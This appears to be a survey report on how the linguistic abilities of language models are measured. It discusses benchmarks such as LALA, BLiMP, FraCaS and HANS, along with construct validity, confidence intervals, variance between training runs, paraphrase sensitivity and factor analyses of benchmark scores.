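Terra scored higher than Sonnet 5 on domains and much lower on frames. The comparison slightly favours Terra, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong and about an eighth of Sonnet 5's pairs contained one. These tasks are technical exercises, so the results show uneven reasoning more than uneven understanding of everyday language.

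### Ambiguity and reference

A model can choose the right label without being able to explain what a sentence means. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for explanations in *The LALA Benchmark*. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions with ideal answers, and six of these experts scored 17 models' responses from 0 to 2. On the 222 questions in the main comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3% of the maximum, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%.

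In one question, a speaker mentions having a lot of backstory, and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and the ideal answer gives both readings. DeepSeek R1 chose the second and described the listener as impatient. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first and described the listener as friendly. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but rejected it, although nothing in the exchange shows which meaning the listener intended.

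Another question depends on a shift of reference. Rob, who is wearing a bright shirt, gives Jane a gardener's telephone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an item of clothing. The open model GPT-OSS 120B instead explained that Rob had bought a record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener.

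The experts also scored the separate skills that each answer required. The table gives the share of these scores that received full credit.

| Models | Logic | Linguistics | Textual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three proprietary models | 73.3% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Twelve open models trained to follow instructions or reason | 47.1% | 34.1% | 27.4% |

The proprietary models did better in every column, but the gap between logic and textual interpretation was about 20 points in both groups, so the better models' results were still uneven. Comparing columns is less reliable than comparing rows, because the literary questions may be harder or need more background knowledge. For example, all 17 models scored zero on explaining how the style of an AI chatbot changes Hamlet's soliloquy. GPT-5.6 Sol took the altered speech as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

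Foster and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and average score among the 14 models with published parameter counts. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Foster and colleagues argue that developers add linguistic skills piecemeal in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their main evidence is that two base models scored below 3%, while post-trained versions from the same families scored between 30% and 49%. But base models are not trained to answer questions, and these two also had a shorter output limit, so the difference may reflect the ability to answer in the expected form more than knowledge of language. In addition, only one human expert scored each answer, and that expert could see the model's name.

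### Rare constructions in the training data

Uneven results could also come from the models' training text. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* with BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests of English grammar rather than inference. The tests use pairs of similar sentences, and the model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

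Llama 3 scored 83.4% on BLiMP with 8 billion parameters and 84.2% with 70 billion. But its score on sentences such as "It's himself that the lawyer praised" fell from 55.0% to 49.6%, which is about chance.

Renduchintala and Bhatia then trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text. It scored below chance on nine of the 67 tests. For each of the nine, they trained a new copy after replacing 1% of the text with machine-written documents that included the construction being tested. The documents read like ordinary news, stories or instructions, and contained only about 3,000 relevant sentences in total. They also trained a control copy with 1% unrelated machine-written text. The table shows five of the nine tests, with an invented pair of sentences for each.

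| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Web text only | With unrelated text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who Ann invited have ever complained. | The guests who only Ann invited have ever complained. | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| It's himself that the lawyer praised. | It's himself that praised the lawyer. | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| The lawyer read which book? | Which did the lawyer read book? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
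| Has the lawyer ever complained? | The lawyer has ever complained. | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| The women who met Alice praised themselves. | The women who met Alice praised herself. | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine scores improved, and six rose above chance. The last test in the table did not improve, perhaps because a misleading noun such as "Alice" is so close to the pronoun. About 30 examples raised the score on the "himself" sentences to 72.3%. With the full 1%, this tiny model was far more accurate on them than Llama 3 70B.

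These repairs barely changed the average. A gain of 48.5 points on one test out of 67 adds only 0.7 points to the mean. In the copy with extra "only" sentences, the mean rose from 74.8% to about 76.1%, partly because a related test also improved. Some repairs lowered other scores. The text with questions such as "The lawyer read which book?" reduced the score on irregular participles from 91.4% to 74.1%.

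Like the earlier improvement in BERT after training on HANS-style pairs, the experiment supports the view that many weak spots come from a lack of examples, but it does not prove this for large models. Unrelated text alone moved some scores by about 11 points, so the smaller gains could be partly noise. Renduchintala and Bhatia also did not test whether such a small addition would work in a model trained on trillions of tokens, or whether it would help with presupposition or ambiguity.

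### The strongest models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to give results by linguistic phenomenon for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model. The closest evidence comes from tests of their predecessors, such as Claude Fable 5 on LALA and the GPT-5.6 models on modal logic.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4% at their highest listed reasoning settings, and Gemini 4 Neon 96.9% at a low setting. These overall scores cannot show whether the models still have trouble with presupposition or ambiguous replies.

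The failures of earlier models can't show whether newer models still have uneven results. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.7% on the same exam, so a single update removed more than half of the errors. Fable 5.2 may have overcome the weaknesses that Foster and colleagues found in Fable 5, or it may have improved mainly in other areas.

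## Do diagnostic suites measure the phenomena they name?

Diagnostic suites often measure something narrower than their category names suggest. A model can fail a negation test because of an odd phrase that was not in its training data, or pass a test on numbers by learning a few rules about wording. Some categories have so few items that chance could explain most differences between models. In some large categories, the score changes by several points when a developer retrains the same model. Suite builders can fix most of these faults, but few suites include all the fixes.

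### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its builders say it measures. Naik and colleagues' negation test has weak construct validity, because adding the phrase "and false is not true" can cause errors even in a model that correctly labels "The dog did not bark" as a contradiction of "The dog barked".

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes its two main checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, scores on two negation tests should correlate more strongly with each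 other than with scores on a test of quantifiers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The standard for evidence was lenient and included authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the figures for diagnostic suites alone could be better or worse.

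One of the review's examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A model can get one wrong because it reasons badly, misreads the question or makes an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills such as reading and arithmetic separately, so that a low score is not attributed to the wrong ability.

### Small categories

FraCaS has 13 problems about attitudes such as belief. Suppose a model gets 10 of them right, or 76.9%. If the 13 problems were a random sample of all possible attitude problems, a Wilson interval would give the range of true success rates that fit this result:

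[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is 10/13, n is 13, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The middle of the interval is (0.769 + 0.148) / 1.296 = 0.708, and the distance to either end is 1.96 × 0.139 / 1.296 = 0.210. The interval for the model's accuracy therefore runs from 49.7% to 91.8%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few items. If the model got all 13 right, this formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 77.2% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that, of several replacements, the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval do best on simulated right-or-wrong data.

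Reducing the uncertainty to about five points either way would take some 270 attitude problems, about twenty times as many as FraCaS has. Testing many categories at once also increases the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. If a researcher compares two equally good models on each of the 33 detailed tags in GLUE's diagnostic set at the 5% significance level, one or two tags can be expected to show a significant difference.

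FraCaS can still be useful for finding faults. One wrong answer about former students led MacCartney and Manning to a gap in NatLog's treatment of adjectives. But linguists chose each FraCaS problem to illustrate a point, so the problems are not a random sample, and a confidence interval cannot correct for that.

### Artifacts in recast and generated items

Automatic methods supply enough items, but they can introduce patterns unrelated to the phenomenon. A model can reject the ungrammatical hypotheses in White and colleagues' paraphrase set without knowing any synonyms, and a model that does know the synonyms can get these items wrong. In an example from Poliak, the premise is that Jerusalem remained under Ottoman control for 400 years. The hypothesis replaces the noun "control" with the verb "regulate", giving "remaining under their regulate", and the gold label is "not entailed". A model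 that knows the two words are close in meaning but overlooks the grammar gets the item wrong.

Test examples generated by rules can contain equally simple patterns. Every pair in Naik and colleagues' antonym test is a contradiction, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that three simple rules could exceed 80% on the numerical reasoning test. For instance, about 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the same label.

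Builders can design tests to avoid such patterns. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, makes each word occur equally often across its test items, so that no single word reveals the answer. The contrast set with "every", "some", "dog" and "poodle" uses the same idea. This does not rule out clues from combinations of words, so a hypothesis-only baseline is still necessary.

### Unfamiliar items and missing abilities

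Liu and colleagues devised inoculation by fine-tuning, the method that Chen and Gao later used to tell a missing ability from a lack of practice. After the extra training on examples from a suite, they test the model on new items from both the suite and its original dataset. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | Liu and colleagues' interpretation | Stress tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
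| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked such items | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness that a few examples cannot repair | Spelling errors, length |
| The score on the original test falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because of artifacts | Numbers |

The models were ESIM and DAM, both trained on MNLI. On word overlap and negation, 100 examples (less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set) were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap between its stress test score and its MNLI score. On spelling errors, even a version of ESIM that read individual letters failed to adapt. The length result is less informative because ESIM had only a 2.5-point gap to close.

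Training on 100 examples closed ESIM's gap on numbers, but its MNLI accuracy dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few sentences, and thought ESIM had instead learned rules about phrases such as "more than". A quick gain on any suite may likewise come from learning narrow rules instead of the skill the suite is named for. Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM, for example, learned to ignore "and false is not true" but not "and green is not red".

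*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar method to eight generated datasets. A semantic fragment is a small part of a language whose sentences have exact translations into logic, so a program can work out the correct labels. Six fragments cover negation, "and" and "or", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives, and two cover monotonicity, one with simple sentences and one with harder ones. In one comparative item, John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John, which leaves open whether Erik is taller than Gordon.

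BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, initially averaged 47.3% on the six logic fragments and 62.8% on the two monotonicity fragments. Richardson and colleagues then trained it further on at most 3,000 examples of a fragment, which often took only minutes. They tried many training settings and kept the version with the best average of its scores on the fragment and the original benchmarks. The table shows the results alongside two baselines.

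| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity fragments | Change in MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | −5.9 points |
| DAM | 71.7% | 93.5% | −6.7 points |
| Simple network, hypothesis only | 49.3% | 56.7% | – |
| Most common label | 34.6% | 34.0% | – |

BERT's low initial scores therefore probably came from a lack of training on such examples. Simple artifacts cannot explain its later scores, which are far above the hypothesis-only baseline. BERT also cannot have memorised the people and places in the logic fragments, because the test items used different names from the training items. DAM, however, seems unable to handle comparatives, because a model that ignores word order cannot distinguish "John is taller than Erik" from "Erik is taller than John", however much training it gets.

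Richardson and colleagues leave open whether BERT learned to reason about quantifiers in general or only in sentences built like the training examples. Models trained on a fragment alone did worse than chance on GLUE's diagnostic set, even though the set includes many of the same logical phenomena. That comparison is harsh, since those models had no other training on inference.

Studies of the same phenomenon can also disagree. In Richardson and colleagues' study, BERT mastered monotonicity after a little further training. In Chen and Gao's, RoBERTa, generally a stronger model, improved little with a similar number of examples. Differences in the test items, the models' earlier training or the training settings could explain the conflicting results. A statement that a model "can learn monotonicity" is therefore incomplete without details of the test and the training.

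### Scores that change from run to run

The 100 copies of BERT had almost the same MNLI accuracy but very different scores on parts of HANS. To look for the cause, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models ten times and tested every copy on 15 NLI datasets or parts of datasets. Between runs, scores on MNLI and SNLI hardly changed, but scores on HANS differed by up to 4 points and scores on Naik and colleagues' numbers test by up to 10.

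Let Cᵢ be 1 if a copy of the model gets item i right and 0 if it does not. The variance of accuracy A over runs, for a test with N items, is then

Var(A) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum covers every pair of items.

The first term comes from items that change separately between right and wrong. The second comes from items that change together, and it can be large if many items are alike. The table shows the square root of each term for BERT, in percentage points. EQUATE tests reasoning about quantities and has a natural part and a generated part.

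| Test | Standard deviation between runs | From separate items | From items changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numbers stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural sentences | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, generated sentences | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

Items that change together account for more than 99% of the variance in scores on HANS and on the numbers test. On HANS, these groups of items matched the templates, so a model that changes how it treats one template gains or loses hundreds of correct answers at once.

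Scores on large generated categories are therefore less precise than they look. If the average correlation between items is 0.1, a score on 1,000 items varies between runs about as much as a score on 10 independent items. A Wilson interval for 1,000 HANS pairs would extend about three points to either side, but it assumes the items are independent.

Choosing a better moment to stop training does not solve the problem. Developers usually keep the version of a model that scores best on MNLI during training. Zhou and colleagues instead chose the version that scored best on most of the diagnostic suite, then tested it on the rest. For BERT, this raised the average on the numbers test from 41.1% to 48.2% and lowered the standard deviation from 3.49 to 2.64 points. But on the word overlap test, the standard deviation rose from 0.88 to 2.70 points.

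The same problem appears in other languages. In *Ad astra or astray*, Tikhonova, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) built entailment and diagnostic datasets for French, German and Swedish and fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model several times. The model's results were unstable in categories involving word meaning, logic and predicate-argument structure, three of GLUE's four headings. Adding English training data could improve and stabilise the results, but some mixtures of features in that data could harm them.

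Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting results from several training runs, with both parts of the variance, and building suites from more varied sentences. Variation between runs matters to a researcher who wants to show that one design or training method handles negation better than another, but a buyer comparing two finished models can ignore it.

### Different lists of phenomena

No standard list of phenomena exists, so suites can sort the same item differently. In GLUE's diagnostic set, "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" entails "Someone has a set of principles to live by". The item has a quantifier tag under lexical semantics and a "universal" tag under logic, so one mistake lowers two scores. FraCaS has no logic category, so a similar problem there would count only under quantifiers.

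The table, based on the survey by Al Jallad and colleagues, compares the main categories of four suites. ALUE is the Arabic suite and CLUE is the Chinese one.

| Phenomenon | FraCaS | GLUE | ALUE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | Own category | Lexical semantics and logic | Lexical semantics, plus a category of their own | No category of their own |
| Double negation | No category of its own | Logic | Logic | Own category |
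| Monotonicity | No category of its own | Logic | Logic | Own category |
| Pronouns and similar expressions | Own category | Predicate-argument structure | Predicate-argument structure | Own category |
| Adjectives | Own category | Predicate-argument structure | Predicate-argument structure | No category of their own |
| World knowledge or common sense | Left out | Own category | Own category | Own category |

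Categories often overlap. GLUE's four headings contain 1,440 entries for 1,104 pairs, and ALUE's five contain 1,737 for 1,147. An older scheme by Bentivogli and colleagues lists apposition, as in "British writer Doris Lessing, recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize", under three of its five headings.

Categories with the same name can also test different abilities. In FraCaS, "Mary used her workstation" entails that Mary is female and that she has a workstation. The FraCaS answer relies on the assumption that "her" refers to Mary, the person named in the sentence. GLUE and ALUE also include items in which the reader must work out from context what a pronoun refers to. A model could do well on the first kind of item and badly on the second, so its "pronoun" score on FraCaS would not be comparable with its score on GLUE or ALUE.

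Even the survey matches the categories inconsistently. Its table of item counts lists 50 CLUE items under ellipsis, 24 under adjectives and 54 under verbs, but none of the nine CLUE categories named in its text covers any of these, so the counts probably belong to other categories.

Al Jallad and colleagues want linguists to build a shared hierarchy of phenomena, similar to an ISO standard. A shared hierarchy would make profiles from different suites easier to compare. It matters less to a developer testing successive versions of one program, who only needs the categories to stay the same. Where a suite's items are public, researchers can also retag them to suit their own question.

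### Rewording

Most suites would also miss a failure that isn't specific to one phenomenon. If "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face", it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face". A model can accept the first hypothesis and reject the second, even though the two don't differ in negation, quantifiers or word meaning.

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested for this weakness in six models fine-tuned on MNLI. For each item that a model had classified correctly, they used a language model to write five new versions of the hypothesis. They kept a version only if the tested model predicted that the old and new hypotheses entailed each other. Two people checked 100 of the rewordings and found 99% equivalent to the original.

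At least one of the five rewordings changed the model's answer for 12.9% of the items on MNLI and 23.7% of those on SNLI and ANLI together. An item counts if even one of the five answers changes, and the test leaves out items that the model first got wrong, so these figures are not drops in accuracy. The ANLI results are also hard to interpret because the models' original accuracy there was often close to chance. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses that any rewording could change.

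Arakelyan and colleagues also report that about half of the changed answers moved to the opposite label, but they count every change from "neutral", which has no opposite. Among entailed MNLI items, 13.4% changed label but only 2.8% changed to "contradiction", so most of the changes were less drastic than one would infer from the reported half.

Even DeBERTa-xlarge, the most accurate of the six models on MNLI at 91.4%, changed its answer on 11.5% of the items. Larger versions of DeBERTa did slightly better than smaller ones on MNLI but not consistently on SNLI.

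Evidence on newer models is mixed, and little of it concerns NLI. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points when school science questions were reworded. *RoParQ* (2025) finds that larger models are usually more consistent, though gaps remain. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on decisions such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Rewording the questions produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the dog, or another such subject, first. However, choosing between two options is a different task from judging entailment, and the paper does not claim that every rewording would be harmless.

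### What a sound phenomenon score would need

A builder who wants a trustworthy negation score could begin by stating what counts as negation, for example whether it includes "without", "unhappy" and "few" as well as "not" and "no". The items should then be a varied sample of that range, with labels that careful readers agree on. Each negated item also needs a partner without the negation, because a model that gets both "The surgeon did not operate" and "The surgeon operated" wrong may be having difficulty with the word "operate".

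A few hundred items from many sentences would be better evidence than thousands from five templates. The builder could write several versions of each item, as Mikami and Yanaka did for Japanese particles, and count an item as fully correct only if the model gets every version right. For multiple-choice questions, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) keeps the answer options in the same order, so only the wording of the question changes. When calculating uncertainty, the builder should treat versions of one item, or items from one template, as a group.

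Before concluding from a low score that a model lacks an ability, a researcher should train it on some examples of the phenomenon and then test it on new sentences with different structures. A high score is evidence of the ability only if it is well above what a strong model can reach when given only the hypothesis. A study of a training method also needs results from several runs.

Finally, the score should agree with results from a negation test that other people built using a different method, and more closely than with results from tests of quantifiers or pronouns. Only 35.2% of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

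## Does a set of separate scores predict more than one general score?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others too, although two models with equal accuracy could have very different abilities. This correlation is the best statistical argument for a single score, because when all the scores rise and fall together, their average contains most of the information in each. In a test on leading models from mid-2026, one average score predicted most of the differences between models on a further benchmark, and three separate scores predicted slightly more. That test compared whole benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about separate scores for negation or quantifiers.

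### From a table of scores to a general factor

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They developed factor analysis to look for a common cause.

For language models, the method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher turns each column into standard scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model. Next, the researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns and looks for a hidden quantity, the factor, that could account for those correlations:

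zᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standard score on benchmark j, and fᵢ is the model's score on the factor. The loading λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on the factor, and eᵢⱼ is the part of zᵢⱼ that the factor does not account for. If two benchmarks are related only through the factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C reproduces all three correlations exactly. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for A but only 49% for C.

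With more benchmarks, one factor rarely fits exactly. Two coding benchmarks might correlate more strongly than their loadings on the first factor imply, and a second factor can account for the extra correlation. To decide how many factors to use, many researchers use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than expected from a table of random numbers of the same size.

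A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including variance specific to one benchmark. In both methods, a large first factor or component means that one number summarises the table well.

### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used both methods on a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of July 6, 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations, where the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice. Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks done with software tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

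The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and every correlation was positive. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks, with an eigenvalue of 9.53. The second had an eigenvalue below 1, which was under the threshold from random data, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability.

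Zhu then left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One prediction used only a model's average on the eleven, and another used the model's scores on three factors extracted from those benchmarks. Zhu fitted the factors and the prediction formula on four fifths of the configurations, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had been tested.

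| Information used | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.741 | 45.9% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77.1% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 80.8% |

Using the three factors instead of the average lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). It also helped on seven of the eight other benchmarks. The separate scores therefore contain some information that a single average loses, although the average captures most of the information in them.

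A test for the number of factors may detect only one even when using three gives better predictions. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from noise, but a weaker one can still improve predictions.

However, the improvement depends on the prediction method. It appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, which both add up weighted scores. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, using three factors instead of the average increased the mean squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu prefers the weighted sums because they made smaller errors with either the factors or the average, and 96 configurations are few for methods that repeatedly split the data into smaller groups. But Zhu's advance plan had not named a method, so the choice was partly based on the results.

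The predictors still included the other three economic benchmarks. One of the eight other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench Hard, closely resembles an economic one, Terminal-Bench v2.1. Part of the gain may therefore come from using one benchmark to predict a very similar one. A phenomenon score would have to help in the same way, with one negation test predicting another better than a general average does.

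### Size, release date and the general factor

A general factor may reflect only that newer and larger models do better at almost everything, rather than an ability. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variance in models' scores on the largest of the three factors. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3.

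Ryan Kearns studied the effect of model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The data cover 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion parameters to more than 100 billion, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating formal arguments and keeping track of shuffled objects.

The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The first factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the variance in the models' scores on that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

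Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory proxy for size. The main evidence is a model that includes size and treats accuracy as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly near chance and near 100%. In this model, the largest factor accounts for only 41% of the shared variance, and the next two account for 36% and 14%. But a version with the same curve and no information about size gave almost identical shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because of the curve rather than the adjustment for size.

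A similar transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Zhu also cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Whether language models have one main ability or several thus depends on the models, the benchmarks and the statistical choices, so prediction is a more useful test than counting factors.

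Prediction tests also show that scores reflect much more than model size. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and used the weaker 80% of models on that task to predict the results of the strongest 20%. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.561 on the transformed scores. The error fell to 1.473 with five principal components of the other tasks, and to 1.156 with five factors from the statistical model that includes size. The difference between the components and the factors was not statistically significant.

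### One scale for 179 models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a general score that does not require every model to take every test. They gave each model m a capability Cₘ and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(Cₘ − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 2, it should score about 88%. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

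The fitted scale accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% in those with more than 40. These scores were among the data used to build the scale, so the percentages measure how well it summarises known results. Ho and colleagues also checked the scale against a model's time horizon, a measure from outside the benchmarks based on how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete. Capability on the scale accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A general score can therefore predict a new result better than a typical benchmark does.

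The scale doesn't capture specialisation. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers had concentrated on different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second component that combined strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Someone buying a model to write software would want to know its score on that component as well as its general score.

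### Why strong correlations can hide differences in grammar

A correlation of 0.79 sounds high, but it leaves a lot of room for error when one benchmark is used to predict another. If r is the correlation, the typical error of the best straight-line prediction is

√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.61 standard deviations.

Guessing the average score on the second benchmark for every model would give a typical error of one standard deviation. Knowing each model's score on the first benchmark reduces that error by less than two fifths. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a typical prediction misses by about six points. The calculation is approximate because Zhu's 0.79 is an average of rank correlations. Using the average of eleven benchmarks instead of one reduced the error to 0.474 standard deviations.

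Predictions are harder still for models of similar strength. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 0.79 and a part specific to the benchmark with a variance of 0.21. Two such benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79. If a researcher keeps only models of similar general strength, so that the variance of the general part falls to a tenth of its former value, the correlation becomes

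0.079 / (0.079 + 0.21) ≈ 0.27.

The models have not changed. Zhang and colleagues' rankings showed the same effect among models of similar size. When models have equal general scores, the general score cannot predict any difference between them. It predicts the same accuracy for the invented Models X and Y on swapped subjects and objects, although their actual accuracies differ by 70 points.

Correlations between whole benchmarks also show little about the phenomena inside them. If two large tests contain the same mix of ten phenomena, and a model's ability on each phenomenon is unrelated to its ability on the others, the total scores will still correlate almost perfectly, because both average the same ten abilities. A strong general factor can therefore appear even when the scores on individual phenomena are uncorrelated.

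Kearns's data are more relevant to the question because all 19 tasks belong to one benchmark. Correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.93, for two tasks about the attributes of listed objects, to 0.11, for judging statements about sports and working out who is lying. But each task mixes many features of language. Random variation may also have lowered some correlations, because both tasks in the weakest pair have only two answer options and 250 questions.

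Factor analysis can miss a weakness that every model has. The ADeLe Team, which develops another way of describing models' abilities, points out that an ability nearly all models share, or nearly all lack, explains none of the differences between them and so cannot appear as a factor. For example, all 100 copies of BERT failed on passives, so a factor analysis of the copies would find almost no differences in that ability to explain, while a phenomenon profile would show the failure.

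### Profiles based on what each item demands

One option between a single score and a long list of phenomena is to rate every test item for the abilities it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to a top level of 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it.

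GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, following written descriptions with three examples for each level. On a sample, its ratings closely matched those five people had agreed on together. For example, a question about what follows from "all A are B", "some B are C" and similar statements may get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

The researchers then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, estimated from questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding harder questions would lower its average accuracy but should leave its ability score about the same. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, reports that a single model can score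 above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on more demanding ones.

A profile can also explain a failure. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the item requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model to predict whether that model would answer each item correctly, using the item's ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer was to guess. They compared these forests with two programs that used the text of the question. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that an item the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

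| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Averaged word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the demand ratings still reached 0.75, and the other two methods did much worse. The ratings therefore capture something about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar tests. Using only six of the scales gave nearly the same accuracy.

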